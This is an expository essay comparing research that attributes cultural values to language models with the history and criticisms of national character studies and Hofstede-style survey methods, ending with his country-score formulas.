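# Do claims about the cultural values of language models repeat the errors of national character studies?

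## The claim that a language model has a culture's values

Since the early 2020s, researchers have asked large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about subjects such as God, divorce and respect for authority. They have compared the answers with surveys of people in many countries and concluded that a model has the values of a particular culture. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) gave five versions of OpenAI's GPT ten questions from international values surveys and reported that all five "exhibit cultural values resembling English-speaking and Protestant European countries". In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with the Chinese ErnieBot and found "distinct cultural perspectives and worldviews" in models from different cultural settings.

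In the 1940s and 1950s, anthropologists and psychologists made similar claims about people in studies of national character, meaning the psychological traits that most people of a nation supposedly share. Critics accused them of stereotyping, poor sampling and reading their own assumptions into their subjects. The field declined in the 1960s, and the anthropologist Margaret Mead, who helped develop it, eventually rejected her own theories, according to a chapter in *Democracy and Homeland Security*. Whether claims about language models repeat the same mistakes depends a good deal on what those claims mean, which depends on how a language model produces an answer.

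### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This choice, which engineers call sampling, usually involves chance. A setting called temperature controls how much. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely continuation, and at higher settings it picks less likely ones more often. A single answer to a survey question is therefore one draw from a distribution. A researcher who asks only once cannot distinguish an answer the model would give 55 times in 100 from one it would give 99 times in 100.

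A model's repeated answers vary more on matters of judgement than on matters of fact. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times on each item at a low temperature. The answers hardly changed on mathematics problems, but they were inconsistent on more than half of the items that asked which emoji belonged to a tweet. Setting the temperature to zero does not entirely remove this variation. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different texts because of how servers batch requests.

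Small changes to the prompt, the text that the model receives, can affect its answers more than chance does. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reversed the order of the answer options on opinion questions, or asked the model to answer with a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries.

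Whether a model's answers depend on the language of the questions is more contested. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave models the same psychological measures in Chinese and in English. The answers leaned towards relationships and context in Chinese, and towards the individual and formal logic in English. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, tested eight models on a larger set of items and found that language made little difference. They wrote their own items because the original ones were not available to them, and they also made the models justify each rating, so the two results do not flatly contradict each other. Together, the results suggest that a language effect found with one set of questions may not appear with another.

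A model's answers also depend on post-training, in which developers train it further before release, using examples of good answers and ratings of its own. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared an American and a Chinese system and found that the answers to some emotional tasks became uniformly cheerful. They attribute this "helpful assistant" manner to post-training. That is plausible, but they tested finished products and had no version without post-training for comparison.

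The other fact is that a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person, can change a model's answers. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), a summary of the work by Lu and his co-authors, reports that telling a model to take the role of a Chinese person moved its answers in English towards those it gave in Chinese. Tao and colleagues used persona prompts even to find the "default" values of GPT. They told it that it was "an average human being" responding to a survey question, and then averaged over ten variants such as "typical person" and "world citizen". Averaging was a sensible precaution against quirks of wording, but the default answers were still given in character.

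### What survey researchers mean by "value" and "culture"

In survey research, a value is a general principle about what is good or important. Zhang and colleagues define human values as socially and culturally shaped principles that guide judgements, preferences and behaviour. Researchers can't observe these principles directly, so they infer them from answers to particular questions. If a respondent says that divorce is never justifiable and that children should learn obedience, the researcher treats both answers as signs of a more general principle.

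Culture, in the same tradition, is the pattern of such values in a population, usually a country. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede ranked countries on traits such as individualism. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists his four conditions for a national value profile. The profile must be descriptive rather than evaluative, rest on more than one source, apply to a statistical majority, and distinguish the population from others. The majority condition allows for millions of Swedes who do not fit the Swedish profile.

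Anthropologists generally mean something else by culture. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) explains that they see it as something people do and argue over in particular settings, with disagreement an ordinary part of it. Most research on language models does not address the choice between these two ideas. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 90 papers and found none that explicitly defined culture. The papers used a dataset in place of a definition, most often one sorted by region or language. This is workable, and perhaps unavoidable, but it leaves the reader to guess what "the model has American values" would mean if it were true.

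### Five claims in one sentence

It could amount to at least five things. For some country X:

1. The model's default answers lie near those of people in X (closeness).
2. The model can answer as people in X would, if a prompt asks it to (imitation).
3. The model holds X's values (possession).
4. It does so because of where its developers made it, or the text on which they trained it (origin).
5. It will treat its users accordingly (treatment).

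The claim that a model is close to a country is the most modest of these and the easiest to check, since it requires only human answers, model answers and a measure of distance. But it can mislead, because some country is always the nearest, however far away it is. Zhang and colleagues placed models and national populations in a space of ten values. Most of the models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Describing such a model as "nearest to Sweden" could be true and still give a poor idea of its answers.

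How close a model's default answers are to a country's does not determine how well it can imitate people from that country. In the study by Tao and colleagues, GPT-4o's default answers were at a distance of 4.10 from those of Jordanians, but the distance fell to 0.36 when the model was told to answer as someone born and living in Jordan. Its default answers were only 0.20 from those of Finns, and telling it to answer as a Finn increased the distance to 2.43. Adilazuarda and colleagues make the general point that a bias in a model's default answers does not prove that the model cannot answer differently.

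Zhang and colleagues define a model's values as a "latent and stable preference structure" that appears across diverse contexts. By that definition, one questionnaire in one format cannot show that a model has values. Didenko and colleagues gave twenty models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action, and varied the topic and the role that the model had to play. Eleven of the models also took the test in Russian and at a second temperature. The ranking of the models broadly held, even where their scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale, which suggests that some differences between models are durable. But scores that move that far cannot consistently place a model near any one country, and no people took the test, so it cannot show whether any model resembles Russians or Americans. A model might also have stable values that belong to no nation, which is roughly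 what Zhang and colleagues conclude.

To say where a model's values came from is to make a claim about causes. Tao and colleagues suggested three possible causes of the cultural lean they found in GPT: the English prompts, the skewed training text, and the values of a development team based in the United States. Their comparison could not show which was responsible. Studies of models from other countries help a little. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1, with no persona prompt for any country, was at a distance of 52 from the United States and 258 from China. If that result is typical, the developer's nationality is a poor guide to a model's values, though the training text might still be a good one. Fortune (2026), covering research in *Nature*, also reported signs that China's controlled media may influence models built outside China, but no evidence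 that Beijing had deliberately manipulated the American companies.

Claims about how a model treats people matter most to its users, and questionnaires give the least direct evidence for them. People's answers to values surveys correlate with some of what they do, but Tao and colleagues warn that we cannot assume this of a model. Jeripity Venkata (2026) examined conduct instead in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, putting ten personal dilemmas to three models on behalf of users from ten countries. The advice was on average more individualist than local survey answers would predict, by about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. But on whether to challenge a manager, the models were more deferential than the surveys predicted, so anyone relying on the label "individualist" would have mispredicted their advice on that question.

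Authors easily slip from one of these claims to another, often within a sentence or two. Tan and colleagues began with multiple-choice answers to psychological scales, which are evidence about closeness. They then wrote of worldviews, which is a claim about possession, and of the cultural context of the training data, which is a claim about origin. To their credit, they also ran separate studies with users, which measured how well people did creative work with a model from their own or another culture. Such results can hold whether or not the model has a worldview.

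### The charge

Nobody seems to have set out the comparison with national character studies in full. AlKhamissi and colleagues come near it, with six faults that they found in tests of models' cultural knowledge and values, but they take anthropology at large as their yardstick. Put together from the two literatures, the argument runs like this:

1. National character studies failed because of errors that one can identify.
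2. Studies of language models' cultural values make the same errors.
3. An error that deprives a conclusion about a nation of its support does the same to a conclusion about a model.
4. So the conclusions about models fail too.

"Fail" here must mean "lack support", because a badly sampled study can still reach a true conclusion by luck, as some descriptions of national character may have done. The argument also holds only if national character studies declined because their methods were flawed, not because they went out of fashion.

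The easiest step to overlook is the assumption that criticisms of national character studies also apply to language models. A handful of emigrants is a poor basis for describing Russians because Russians differ from one another. Whether a language model contains similar variety, and whether a few prompts misrepresent it in the same way, are questions about models that the history of anthropology cannot settle.

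Claims about a language model's cultural values may repeat four errors of national character studies. The first is in sampling. Investigators who studied a culture at a distance, without visiting it, worked from emigrants, prisoners, films and books. Those who study models choose a prompt, a language, a temperature and a number of runs, and these choices determine which of the model's possible answers they see. The second is stereotyping, which means treating a belief about the typical member of a group as a fact about its members. Researchers who prompt a model to answer as "a person from Egypt" come close to asking for a stereotype. The third is projection, which means reading the investigator's own assumptions into the subject. A collectivism scale presupposes a respondent with a self to weigh against the group, and Sun and Wang object that a language model has no self. The fourth is attributing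 values to an origin, such as the way a nation raises its infants or the country where a company has its offices, without evidence that rules out other explanations.

The argument has a strong and a weak version. The strong version holds that the whole enterprise is unsound, because asking which culture's values a model has is a mistake that a better questionnaire would not fix. Hu and colleagues lean this way. They argue that models do not have culture in the human sense and propose to study "machine culture" separately. In the weak version, only particular inferences are unsound. Khan and colleagues are closer to this version, although they are among the severest critics of these surveys. They write that their results should not be taken to show that such evaluations are "fundamentally invalid", and they recommend that researchers register their designs in advance and invite others to try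 to break the results.

The strong version of the objection has force against the claim that a language model holds a culture's values, since holding a value may well require a kind of mind that language models lack. But it does very little to undermine the claim that a model's answers are close to those typical of a culture. One can say that a model's answers to ten questions lie near the Swedish average without supposing that the model believes anything, much as one can say that a dictionary's spellings are British.

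The weak version may be right about some studies and wrong about others, so somebody has to check each study for each error. Some of the errors are much easier to correct than they used to be. Zhang and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, whereas no anthropologist in 1945 could interview an informant a thousand times without him remembering the earlier interviews. Repetition on that scale helps with chance, and with the effects of wording if the researcher varies the wording. It doesn't help with projection, because repeating a question doesn't remove the researcher's unwarranted assumptions from it.

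## National character studies: what they claimed and why they lost standing

Most of the people critics accused of these errors were anthropologists who had set out to help win the Second World War. Collins recounts in *Culture on the Front Lines* that Margaret Mead, Ruth Benedict, Gregory Bateson and others formed a Committee on National Morale at the end of 1939 to put anthropology at the service of the American government. Several of them later wrote about foreign nations for agencies such as the Office of War Information. In *National Character*, the sociologist Arvid Brodersen wrote in 1957 that this work was meant to help the Allies get on with one another and fight enemies they did not understand. Mead, for example, wrote about relations between American troops and their British hosts. The English scholar Geoffrey Gorer advised the Allies not to attack the Japanese emperor, because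 doing so would rally ordinary Japanese people to his defence.

After the war the anthropologists turned to the Soviet Union. In 1947 Benedict began a large project at Columbia University, Research in Contemporary Cultures, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. In *On the Study of National Character*, the anthropologist David Mandelbaum (1953) warned against overstating the anthropologists' ties to government. He wrote that officials had not eagerly sought answers from anthropologists. Often, anthropologists who were already on the government payroll and had little vital work to do had proposed the studies themselves. But he also feared that a field tied to current political tensions would produce poorer results. The tensions certainly harmed the research by closing the countries that the anthropologists most wanted to visit.

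### From child-rearing to character

These anthropologists did not think race explained the differences between nations. In *What Makes the Soviet Character?*, Mead (1951) asked her readers to imagine exchanging a hundred Russian babies for a hundred American ones. She assumed that each group would grow up indistinguishable from the other children in its new country. But she was not satisfied with the usual explanation that children become Russian or American by habit and imitation. She wanted to know what mothers did, how infants responded and how the mothers reacted in turn.

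The anthropologist Ralph Linton set out the reasoning in 1945, in a preface to a book by the psychoanalyst Abram Kardiner. He started from four postulates, which Brodersen quotes in full:

1. Early experiences have a lasting effect on personality.
2. Similar experiences tend to produce similar personalities.
3. Families in the same society raise their children in similar, though never identical, ways, because they follow the same customs.
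4. These customs differ from one society to another.

Linton concluded that if all four are true, the members of a society will share many elements of personality, and the typical personality will differ between societies.

Linton's wording is more careful than the field's reputation might suggest, since he wrote only of tendencies and "many elements". But his conclusion is vague, because "many elements" could mean nearly all of a personality or only a few habits. The third postulate is less plausible for larger societies. Families in one village may well treat their babies alike, but landowners, factory workers and peasants in a country of many millions may not. The second postulate is a claim about child psychology, which anthropologists could not establish by describing customs.

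Linton and Kardiner called the shared part of personality "basic personality". Kelly, Chao and colleagues explain in *Culture and Personality* that, in Kardiner's theory, customs such as child training and family structure form the basic personality, which then shapes a society's religion and art. This second step matters for what came later because, if a people's art grows out of their personality, an investigator can hope to learn about the personality from the art.

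Cora Du Bois, who had worked with Kardiner, lived on the island of Alor, now part of Indonesia, between 1937 and 1939, collecting life histories and giving personality tests. The islanders varied a good deal, and in *The People of Alor* (1944) she proposed a more modest concept, "modal personality", the type that occurs most often in a population. Linton took up the idea, and an encyclopedia article also called *National Character* credits him with it.

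If 40 people in 100 have one type of personality and the other 60 are divided evenly among three other types, the first type is the modal personality, even though most people don't have it. Basic personality is a bolder idea, because it is supposedly present in nearly everyone, underneath their individual differences. A study can support a claim about modal personality by counting, but to support a claim about basic personality it must also show that people who look different share something that is hard to observe.

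Neither concept required a nation to have traits that no other nation had. Brodersen explains that each trait exists everywhere, and that the researchers thought a people was distinctive in how it combined and organised its traits. This answers the easy objection that many Englishmen are impulsive and many Italians reserved, but it also makes the claim harder to check, because a combination of traits is harder to measure than one trait.

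### Studying a culture at a distance

Anthropologists normally live among the people they study. They could not do this in Germany, Japan and then the Soviet Union, so they turned to what Mead and her colleague Rhoda Métraux called the study of culture at a distance. Their evidence came from people, mostly emigrants, and from documents ranging from folk tales to newspaper cartoons. The British psychiatrist Henry Dicks interviewed German prisoners of war, Bateson analysed German cinema, and the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson analysed *Mein Kampf*. Investigators were interested in what a film might reveal about the people who made and enjoyed it, more than in what it meant to a critic.

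Mead described how her team used such evidence to study the Soviet character. They first built a picture of Russians before the Revolution from émigrés' memories and old writings. They then built one of the Bolsheviks, and studied what the regime published about schools, factories and the care of children. Finally, they asked how the children of traditional Russians would turn out if Bolsheviks set the conditions of their upbringing. Mead therefore largely deduced her account of the young Soviet citizen. She admitted that direct evidence about such people was "the very scrappiest", and that her team had Soviet films but did not know when Soviet audiences laughed or wept.

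Mead compared the method to that of a palaeontologist, who can reconstruct an extinct animal from part of its skeleton because he knows how whole animals fit together. She thought that an anthropologist who has studied small societies similarly knows how whole cultures fit together. But a palaeontologist can check his reconstruction against complete skeletons of related animals. The complete cultures Mead knew best were those of small communities, and it was an open question whether Soviet culture fitted together as theirs did.

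### Benedict on Japan

The most famous study made at a distance is *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword* (Benedict, 1946), a book about Japan. Benedict writes that she received the assignment in June 1944. Americans were asking whether Japan would surrender without an invasion, whether to bomb the emperor's palace, and whether the Japanese would need permanent martial law after the war.

She could not make a field trip, which she considered the most important technique of her profession. She read memoirs, Western accounts of Japan and the one existing anthropological study of a Japanese village. She also interviewed Japanese people in the United States who had grown up in Japan. She particularly thanked Robert Hashima, who was born in America, grew up in Japan and returned to America in 1941, where the government interned him and then employed him in Washington. She watched Japanese films and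 discussed them with Japanese viewers, who often understood the plots and the characters' motives quite differently than she did. This was a sensible way to catch her own assumptions before they got into the book.

Benedict's evidence for claims about rules is fairly good. Some of her informants defended Japanese conventions and others hated them, but they agreed on what the conventions were. She argued that a few confirmations are enough in such matters, because almost any Japanese person can say who bows to whom. That seems right, since a handful of competent people can report a rule that exists only because everyone knows it.

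But she also wanted to describe the "assumptions about the conduct of life" behind the rules, such as confidence in hierarchy and a belief that spirit is superior to matter. One of her examples is a wartime radio story about an air-force captain who counted his returning planes, made his report at headquarters and fell down dead. The broadcaster said his body was already cold because he had died much earlier and his spirit had delivered the report. Benedict says educated Japanese did not laugh at this and were sure that listeners in Japan would not take it for a tall tale.

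The broadcast is good evidence of what a Japanese propagandist thought would work in wartime, but weaker evidence of what a farmer privately believed, and it can hardly show what Japanese people had believed twenty years earlier. Hashima's experience was limited in a similar way, because the Japan he left in 1941 was under militarist rule. Japanese scholars later objected that Benedict had mistaken the ideology of one class during an extraordinary period for the permanent culture of the whole country.

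Her description is also difficult to contradict. She wrote that the Japanese are aggressive and unaggressive, loyal and treacherous, brave and timid, and any behaviour would fit one half of such a list. But she offered the list as a puzzle, which she explained by arguing that Japanese people follow different rules in different situations. She wanted to identify when one could count on courtesy and when one could not, and claims of that kind can be tested. Mandelbaum reported, however, that some reviewers complained she mostly described how people said one ought to behave and said little about how far they actually did.

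Benedict wrote that the ideal authority for any statement in her book would be "anybody", the ordinary Japanese person in the street. A page later she added that this person was not necessarily the judge of her analysis, because he does not put his own assumptions into words and would find an explanation written for Americans laboured. Both remarks are reasonable, but together they mean that informants could correct her description of bowing more easily than her interpretation of what it meant. Such interpretation was the more ambitious part of the book.

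### Gorer on swaddling

Gorer's work on Russia did more damage to the field's reputation. For *Some Aspects of the Psychology of the People of Great Russia* (1949), Gorer drew on the Columbia project's interviews with Russians and other people who knew Russian life, as well as on books, films and photographs. He learned that Russian mothers traditionally swaddled their babies in bands of cloth, so tightly that the babies could not move their arms or legs. The mothers kept them swaddled day and night for about the first nine months, undoing the bands only to feed, wash or change them.

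Gorer suggested that this restraint might contribute to frustration and hostility in the adult. He also thought that the alternation between complete restraint and sudden freedom might be related to the unpredictable swings that many observers had attributed to Russians, from violence to gentleness or from indulgence to abstinence. Mead added that a baby who sees a crowded, lively world but can never touch it might grow up to confuse thinking with doing.

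Gorer had reasonable evidence for the custom of swaddling, and several observers had described the adult trait, but he lacked evidence that one led to the other. The obvious test was to compare Russians whose mothers had swaddled them with Russians whose mothers had not, and this may have been possible. Mead reported that the Soviet government had campaigned against swaddling and that most parents still did it, but probably less tightly and for less time. She did not suggest checking whether the adult trait had weakened in the families that changed, as it should have if the hypothesis was right.

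Gorer and Mead both qualified their claims in ways their critics tended to forget. Gorer stressed "as forcibly as possible" that swaddling was only one of many likely influences, and complained that readers of his earlier essay on Japan had wrongly accused him of tracing everything to toilet training. Mead wrote that swaddling would not necessarily have the same effects in another culture. In her view, the important factor was Russian adults' idea of human beings as strong, passionate creatures in need of control, which they conveyed to their children in the way they handled them.

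Her qualification deals with the awkward fact that many Eastern peoples swaddled their babies and Western Europeans had once done so too. But if swaddling has these effects only where parents already hold Russian attitudes, the attitudes might produce the adult character without the swaddling. Dicks, who interviewed Soviet defectors, seems not to have needed the swaddling theory. Brodersen noticed that Dicks described the same swings of mood and often quoted Gorer with approval, but never mentioned the theory.

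According to the encyclopedia article *National Character*, some opponents took Gorer's statements out of context to make them look ridiculous. Collins quotes a passage that was easy to ridicule, in which Gorer explained the chief theoretical quarrel between Lenin and Rosa Luxemburg as a dispute over whether workers could grow up straight without the "swaddling" authority of the party's Central Committee. Gorer uses swaddling there only as a metaphor for party discipline, so the passage is not evidence that real swaddling influenced anyone's politics.

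### The general criticisms

The objections to these two studies applied to much of the field. The sociologists Alfred Lindesmith and Anselm Strauss published a severe review in 1950, which *National Character* summarises. They found that researchers ignored how much people vary even in small and isolated societies, relied on selected informants, defined their terms loosely and did not always separate observation from interpretation. They particularly criticised the psychoanalytic explanations, which investigators devised after the fact and could not test.

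Mead answered the complaint about informants in a 1953 survey of the field. She argued that any member of a group is a "perfect sample" of its shared pattern, as long as the investigator knows exactly where that person stands in the group. A new Harvard graduate with Chinese-American parents and a deaf-mute from an old Boston family would then be equally good samples of American character, once the investigator had accounted for their individual positions and characteristics. Mandelbaum replied that this amounts to saying that two people are alike if one subtracts all their differences. To know which differences to subtract, the investigator must already have studied many Americans.

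The dispute rested on a comparison between culture and language. A linguist can work out a language's grammar from very few speakers, and Mead believed that anthropologists could study the rest of culture in the same way. Mandelbaum accepted this only for customs that leave people little choice. Speakers must follow nearly the same grammar to be understood, but they have much more freedom in their art or economic life. The method therefore works for the parts of a culture that constrain people as grammar does, and nobody had shown that character is one of them.

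The evidence for the causal claims was even weaker. Harold Orlansky reviewed the research on infant care in 1949 and found little support for the belief that particular ways of feeding or training a baby produce particular personalities. Brodersen reported that experimental and clinical psychologists similarly thought the national character school was claiming more than the evidence supported. He also cited the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn, who had observed that happy, harmonious children in Navaho families became suspicious, anxious adults. Kluckhohn began to wonder whether his colleagues were paying too much attention to infancy and too little to what happened later.

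Collins also calls the reasoning circular, because researchers inferred a culture partly from how its people raised children, then cited the culture's effect on those children as proof that culture moulds personality. The swaddling case raises a related suspicion that an investigator who starts with a belief about the adults' character can search dozens of nursery customs for one that resembles it, and will probably find one.

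Brodersen thought the neglect of history was possibly the most serious fault. Anthropologists had trained in small societies, which they assumed changed slowly, and they applied the same assumption to countries that had just been through revolutions and world wars. He also doubted that a modern nation had a single character. Dicks had at least distinguished between Russian peasants and the Russian elite, but Brodersen thought that an adequate study might have to cover many classes, professions and religions, and that social science was decades away from being able to do this.

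The encyclopedia article also raises a problem that better sampling would not solve. People in West Germany behaved very differently in the 1960s from the way Germans had behaved under Hitler. Their personalities may have changed, or the same mixture of personalities may have been there all along, and new institutions gave power to different people and rewarded different conduct. If the second explanation is right, a nation's behavior is poor evidence of its people's personalities.

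### The defence and the repair

Defenders of the field could reply that the critics were judging it by aims it did not have. In a note to Gorer's paper, Mead stated that the methods were unsuitable for establishing "statistical frequencies of any sort". They were meant to find regularities from which other researchers might derive and test predictions. Mead made some predictions herself. In 1951 she wrote that young Soviet citizens would dream of throwing off the regime, but only to replace it with another absolute one. To her credit, this prediction could have turned out to be false, but she did not say how many young people she meant or how anyone might check.

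The two sides were also closer on procedure than they sounded. Mandelbaum pointed out that Mead's 1953 survey ended by recommending extensive sampling, to find out how common a pattern was, followed by prediction and experiment. He complained that this did not fit the rest of her argument, and that researchers rarely carried out such a programme in full. One reason was the labour of establishing national character by scientifically valid methods, which Linton himself wrote in 1951 would be "staggering".

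Benedict had a better defence, which was that somebody had to do the slower work of understanding a society before polling it. A poll can measure how many Japanese people support the government, but an American learns little from the figure unless he knows what they think a government is. Americans can poll one another successfully because they already share the background that makes the questions intelligible. Benedict called polls a valuable technique, and none of the criticisms of her sampling shows that she was wrong about the need for this earlier work.

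Brodersen's verdict was fairly generous. He thought the studies had produced new insights, and that even their difficulties were useful because they showed what later researchers would need. More importantly, the anthropologists had proposed a mechanism, the upbringing of children, that others could investigate. Earlier writers had attributed national character to race, climate, religion or great men without working out any of these theories in detail. We can now say where the anthropologists went wrong partly because they were so specific.

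Alex Inkeles and Daniel Levinson proposed the most influential revision of the concept in 1954. Inkeles (1989) recalls in *National Character Revisited* that they defined national character as the "mode or modes" of the distribution of personality in a society. The plural allowed for a nation to have several common personality types, some of which might also be common abroad, so a French doctor might have more in common with a German doctor than with a French farmer. Inkeles thought earlier researchers had missed this partly because their samples were small, uniform and unrepresentative. The definition also separated personality from institutions and from what governments do, so that researchers could investigate how they were related instead of assuming it.

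By 1969 Inkeles was optimistic, because researchers had begun to put standard questions to large, representative samples in several countries at once. Twenty years later he was less optimistic, although the new surveys were good enough to establish some stable differences between countries. In ten surveys from 1976 to 1986, 38 to 49 per cent of Dutch people said they were very happy, and over the period the Netherlands ranked first among ten European countries. Inkeles was prepared to call this a national character trait. It distinguished the Netherlands from Italy, but in every survey most Dutch people did not say they were very happy.

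Inkeles then tried to describe the character of two nations, and some of the earlier problems recurred. An assistant searched surveys of Danes and Dutch people for questions with some psychological meaning on which the two clearly differed, usually by at least ten percentage points. Most questions showed no such difference, but several dozen did, and from these Inkeles described the Dutch as a people who feel constrained by life and take burdens on themselves. One question was whether people should follow orders that they do not fully agree with, and 57 per cent of Danes said yes, against 39 per cent of the Dutch. Inkeles took this as a sign that Danes were relaxed about authority and accepted things as they were. Someone with a different picture of Denmark could have used the same figures to call the Danes submissive, because a representative sample could establish how many Danes said yes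 but not what they meant by it. Inkeles did say that his conclusions were very tentative and that some of the answers contradicted them.

### What the field gave up and what it kept

By 1957, according to Brodersen, the scholars most involved in national character studies had largely moved on to other subjects. Both criticism and changing fashion contributed to the decline. Collins suggests that the many jokes about swaddling may have done more harm than careful objections such as those of the anthropologist Anthony Wallace, who in 1952 attacked the assumption that a culture shapes all its members in the same way. Anthropologists were also becoming more interested in ecology and material conditions, and Mead was losing influence among them. But Lindesmith and Strauss, Mandelbaum and others had published their main objections while the field was still active, and the strength of those objections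 does not depend on its later decline.

These criticisms do not weaken all the claims of national character studies equally. The idea that infant care is the key to a nation's adult character has the least remaining support, and the idea that nearly everyone in a large modern country shares one basic personality has only a little more. Descriptions of shared rules held up better. *Another The Chrysanthemum and the Sword?*, a later symposium paper on Japan, doubts that the country has the single consistent culture Benedict described, but argues that Japanese people do have widely shared ways of behaving and of giving things meaning.

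Kelly and colleagues report that the researchers who remained in the wider field of culture and personality renamed it psychological anthropology, partly to escape the stigma. National character survived longer in business and in training for intercultural communication. Comparing whole nations became mainly the work of sociologists, political scientists and psychologists who used questionnaires. Their samples were far better than Benedict's or Gorer's, but Inkeles regretted in 1989 that few of the questions in the large general surveys measured basic values and that, to his knowledge, none of those surveys included a standard personality test.

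## How surveys turn people's answers into scores for countries

When Inkeles expressed this regret, a large IBM survey about values at work was already famous. The company had questioned its employees around the world between 1967 and 1973, and Hofstede used their answers to compare countries in *Culture's Consequences* (1980).

Hofstede later connected his work to national character studies. In 2011 he wrote that his dimensions were what Inkeles and Levinson, in their review of the field, had called "standard analytic issues", which are problems that every society supposedly has to solve, such as how people relate to authority, how they see themselves and how they handle conflict. He thought the answers of IBM's employees had led him to nearly the same list. For example, dependence on one's boss corresponded to the problem of authority, and he turned it into a dimension called power distance.

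Hofstede combined theory with statistics to define his dimensions, according to *Religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism, and societal tranquility*, an article on the World Values Survey. He built the dimension of uncertainty avoidance around a question about how often employees felt nervous or tense at work, and looked for other questions whose answers correlated with it. Individualism and masculinity came from an analysis of 14 questions about what people wanted from a job. Hofstede and his colleague Michael Minkov admitted that IBM had not really designed its questionnaire to reveal national differences in values, as Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) point out in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*. Choosing the questions after collecting the answers does little harm if researchers then test them on new people, and much of the argument about Hofstede concerns the results of those tests.

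Hofstede kept the older idea that a nation shapes how its members think, and called culture "the collective programming of the mind". But he could calculate a country's score without any theory of how mothers raise their babies. Unlike the earlier studies, his used matched samples and explicit arithmetic.

### Matched samples

Hofstede wrote in 2013 that samples are matched if they are "similar in all measurable respects except their nationality". He compared employees in the same seven occupational categories in 40 national subsidiaries of IBM. If Swedish and Mexican engineers at IBM answer differently on average, their employer and occupation are unlikely to be the reason, so nationality is a plausible explanation. Mead had wanted to allow for each informant's position in society. Hofstede had much less need to do so because he compared people who held the same position.

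Hofstede's method supports claims about differences between countries, but not about where a whole population stands, because Swedes who worked for IBM in 1970 were not typical Swedes. He therefore warned users of his later questionnaires not to expect to reproduce his published scores with a new kind of respondent, though they usually reproduce the differences between countries.

One of Hofstede's examples was a study of 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in the United Arab Emirates. Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa, who ran the study, were surprised that the students' scores differed from Hofstede's published scores for the Arab region, which came from 141 IBM employees. Hofstede replied that the two sets of scores were not comparable, and that similar scores would have been surprising.

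Hofstede was less careful when he then interpreted the students' answers himself. Students from Egypt and Syria had tended to score higher on masculinity, and those from Lebanon lower. He wrote that this explained "the antagonisms in Egypt and Syria, and the traditional compromises in Lebanon", although Lebanon had fought a civil war from 1975 to 1990. The samples ranged from 24 to 89 students per country, all from one university in the Emirates. Hofstede did say that people who knew these countries better might find different clues. But he had used the average answers of a few dozen students in another country to explain a nation's politics, much as the wartime anthropologists had done with emigrants.

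The best-known criticism of the original study came from the management scholar Brendan McSweeney in 2002. He objected that some samples were tiny. In Pakistan, IBM questioned 37 employees in the first round and 70 in the second. He also objected to the reasoning behind the matching. To conclude that only nationality could explain the remaining differences, Hofstede had to assume that IBM's company culture and the effects of each occupation were the same everywhere. But a job at IBM may have attracted a more unusual sort of person in Pakistan than in Sweden, in which case the samples differed in more than nationality even when job titles matched.

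Hofstede answered that he had measured differences between nations, which any equivalent samples could show, and that his scores correlated with many measures other people had collected independently. He agreed that nations were not ideal units, but said they were usually the only ones available. His reply reasonably answers the complaint that IBM employees are untypical, but they may still be untypical to different degrees in different countries. The outside correlations make it less likely that the scores merely reflect who happened to be recruited, but they don't establish that any one country's score is accurate, least of all a score based on a few dozen respondents.

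Other researchers built surveys on the same general plan. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz surveyed schoolteachers and university students in 38 nations about basic values. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* lists four versions of his questionnaire, some of which describe a person and ask how much the respondent resembles that person. The GLOBE project surveyed middle managers in 62 societies about culture and leadership. The version of its survey that *LLM-GLOBE* (2024) adapts for language models has 75 items, which respondents answer on a scale from 1 to 7.

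### A country score, worked out

Hofstede revised his questionnaire several times, and researchers who test language models commonly use the latest version, the Values Survey Module 2013. It has 24 questions about values and six about the respondent. A country's score on each of the six dimensions comes from four of the value questions. In the formulas below, m04 means a country's average answer to question 4, and C is a constant that can differ between dimensions. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) reproduces these formulas from the manual, and *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022) gives the same ones.

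| Dimension | What a high score is supposed to indicate | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | People with little power accept and expect inequality | 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C |
| Individualism | People look after themselves and their immediate families | 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C |
| Masculinity | A preference for achievement, assertiveness and material success | 35(m05 − m03) + 35(m08 − m10) + C |
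| Uncertainty avoidance | Discomfort with ambiguous situations | 40(m18 − m15) + 25(m21 − m24) + C |
| Long-term orientation | Thrift and education as preparation for the future | 40(m13 − m14) + 25(m19 − m22) + C |
| Indulgence | Freedom to enjoy life and have fun | 35(m12 − m11) + 40(m17 − m16) + C |

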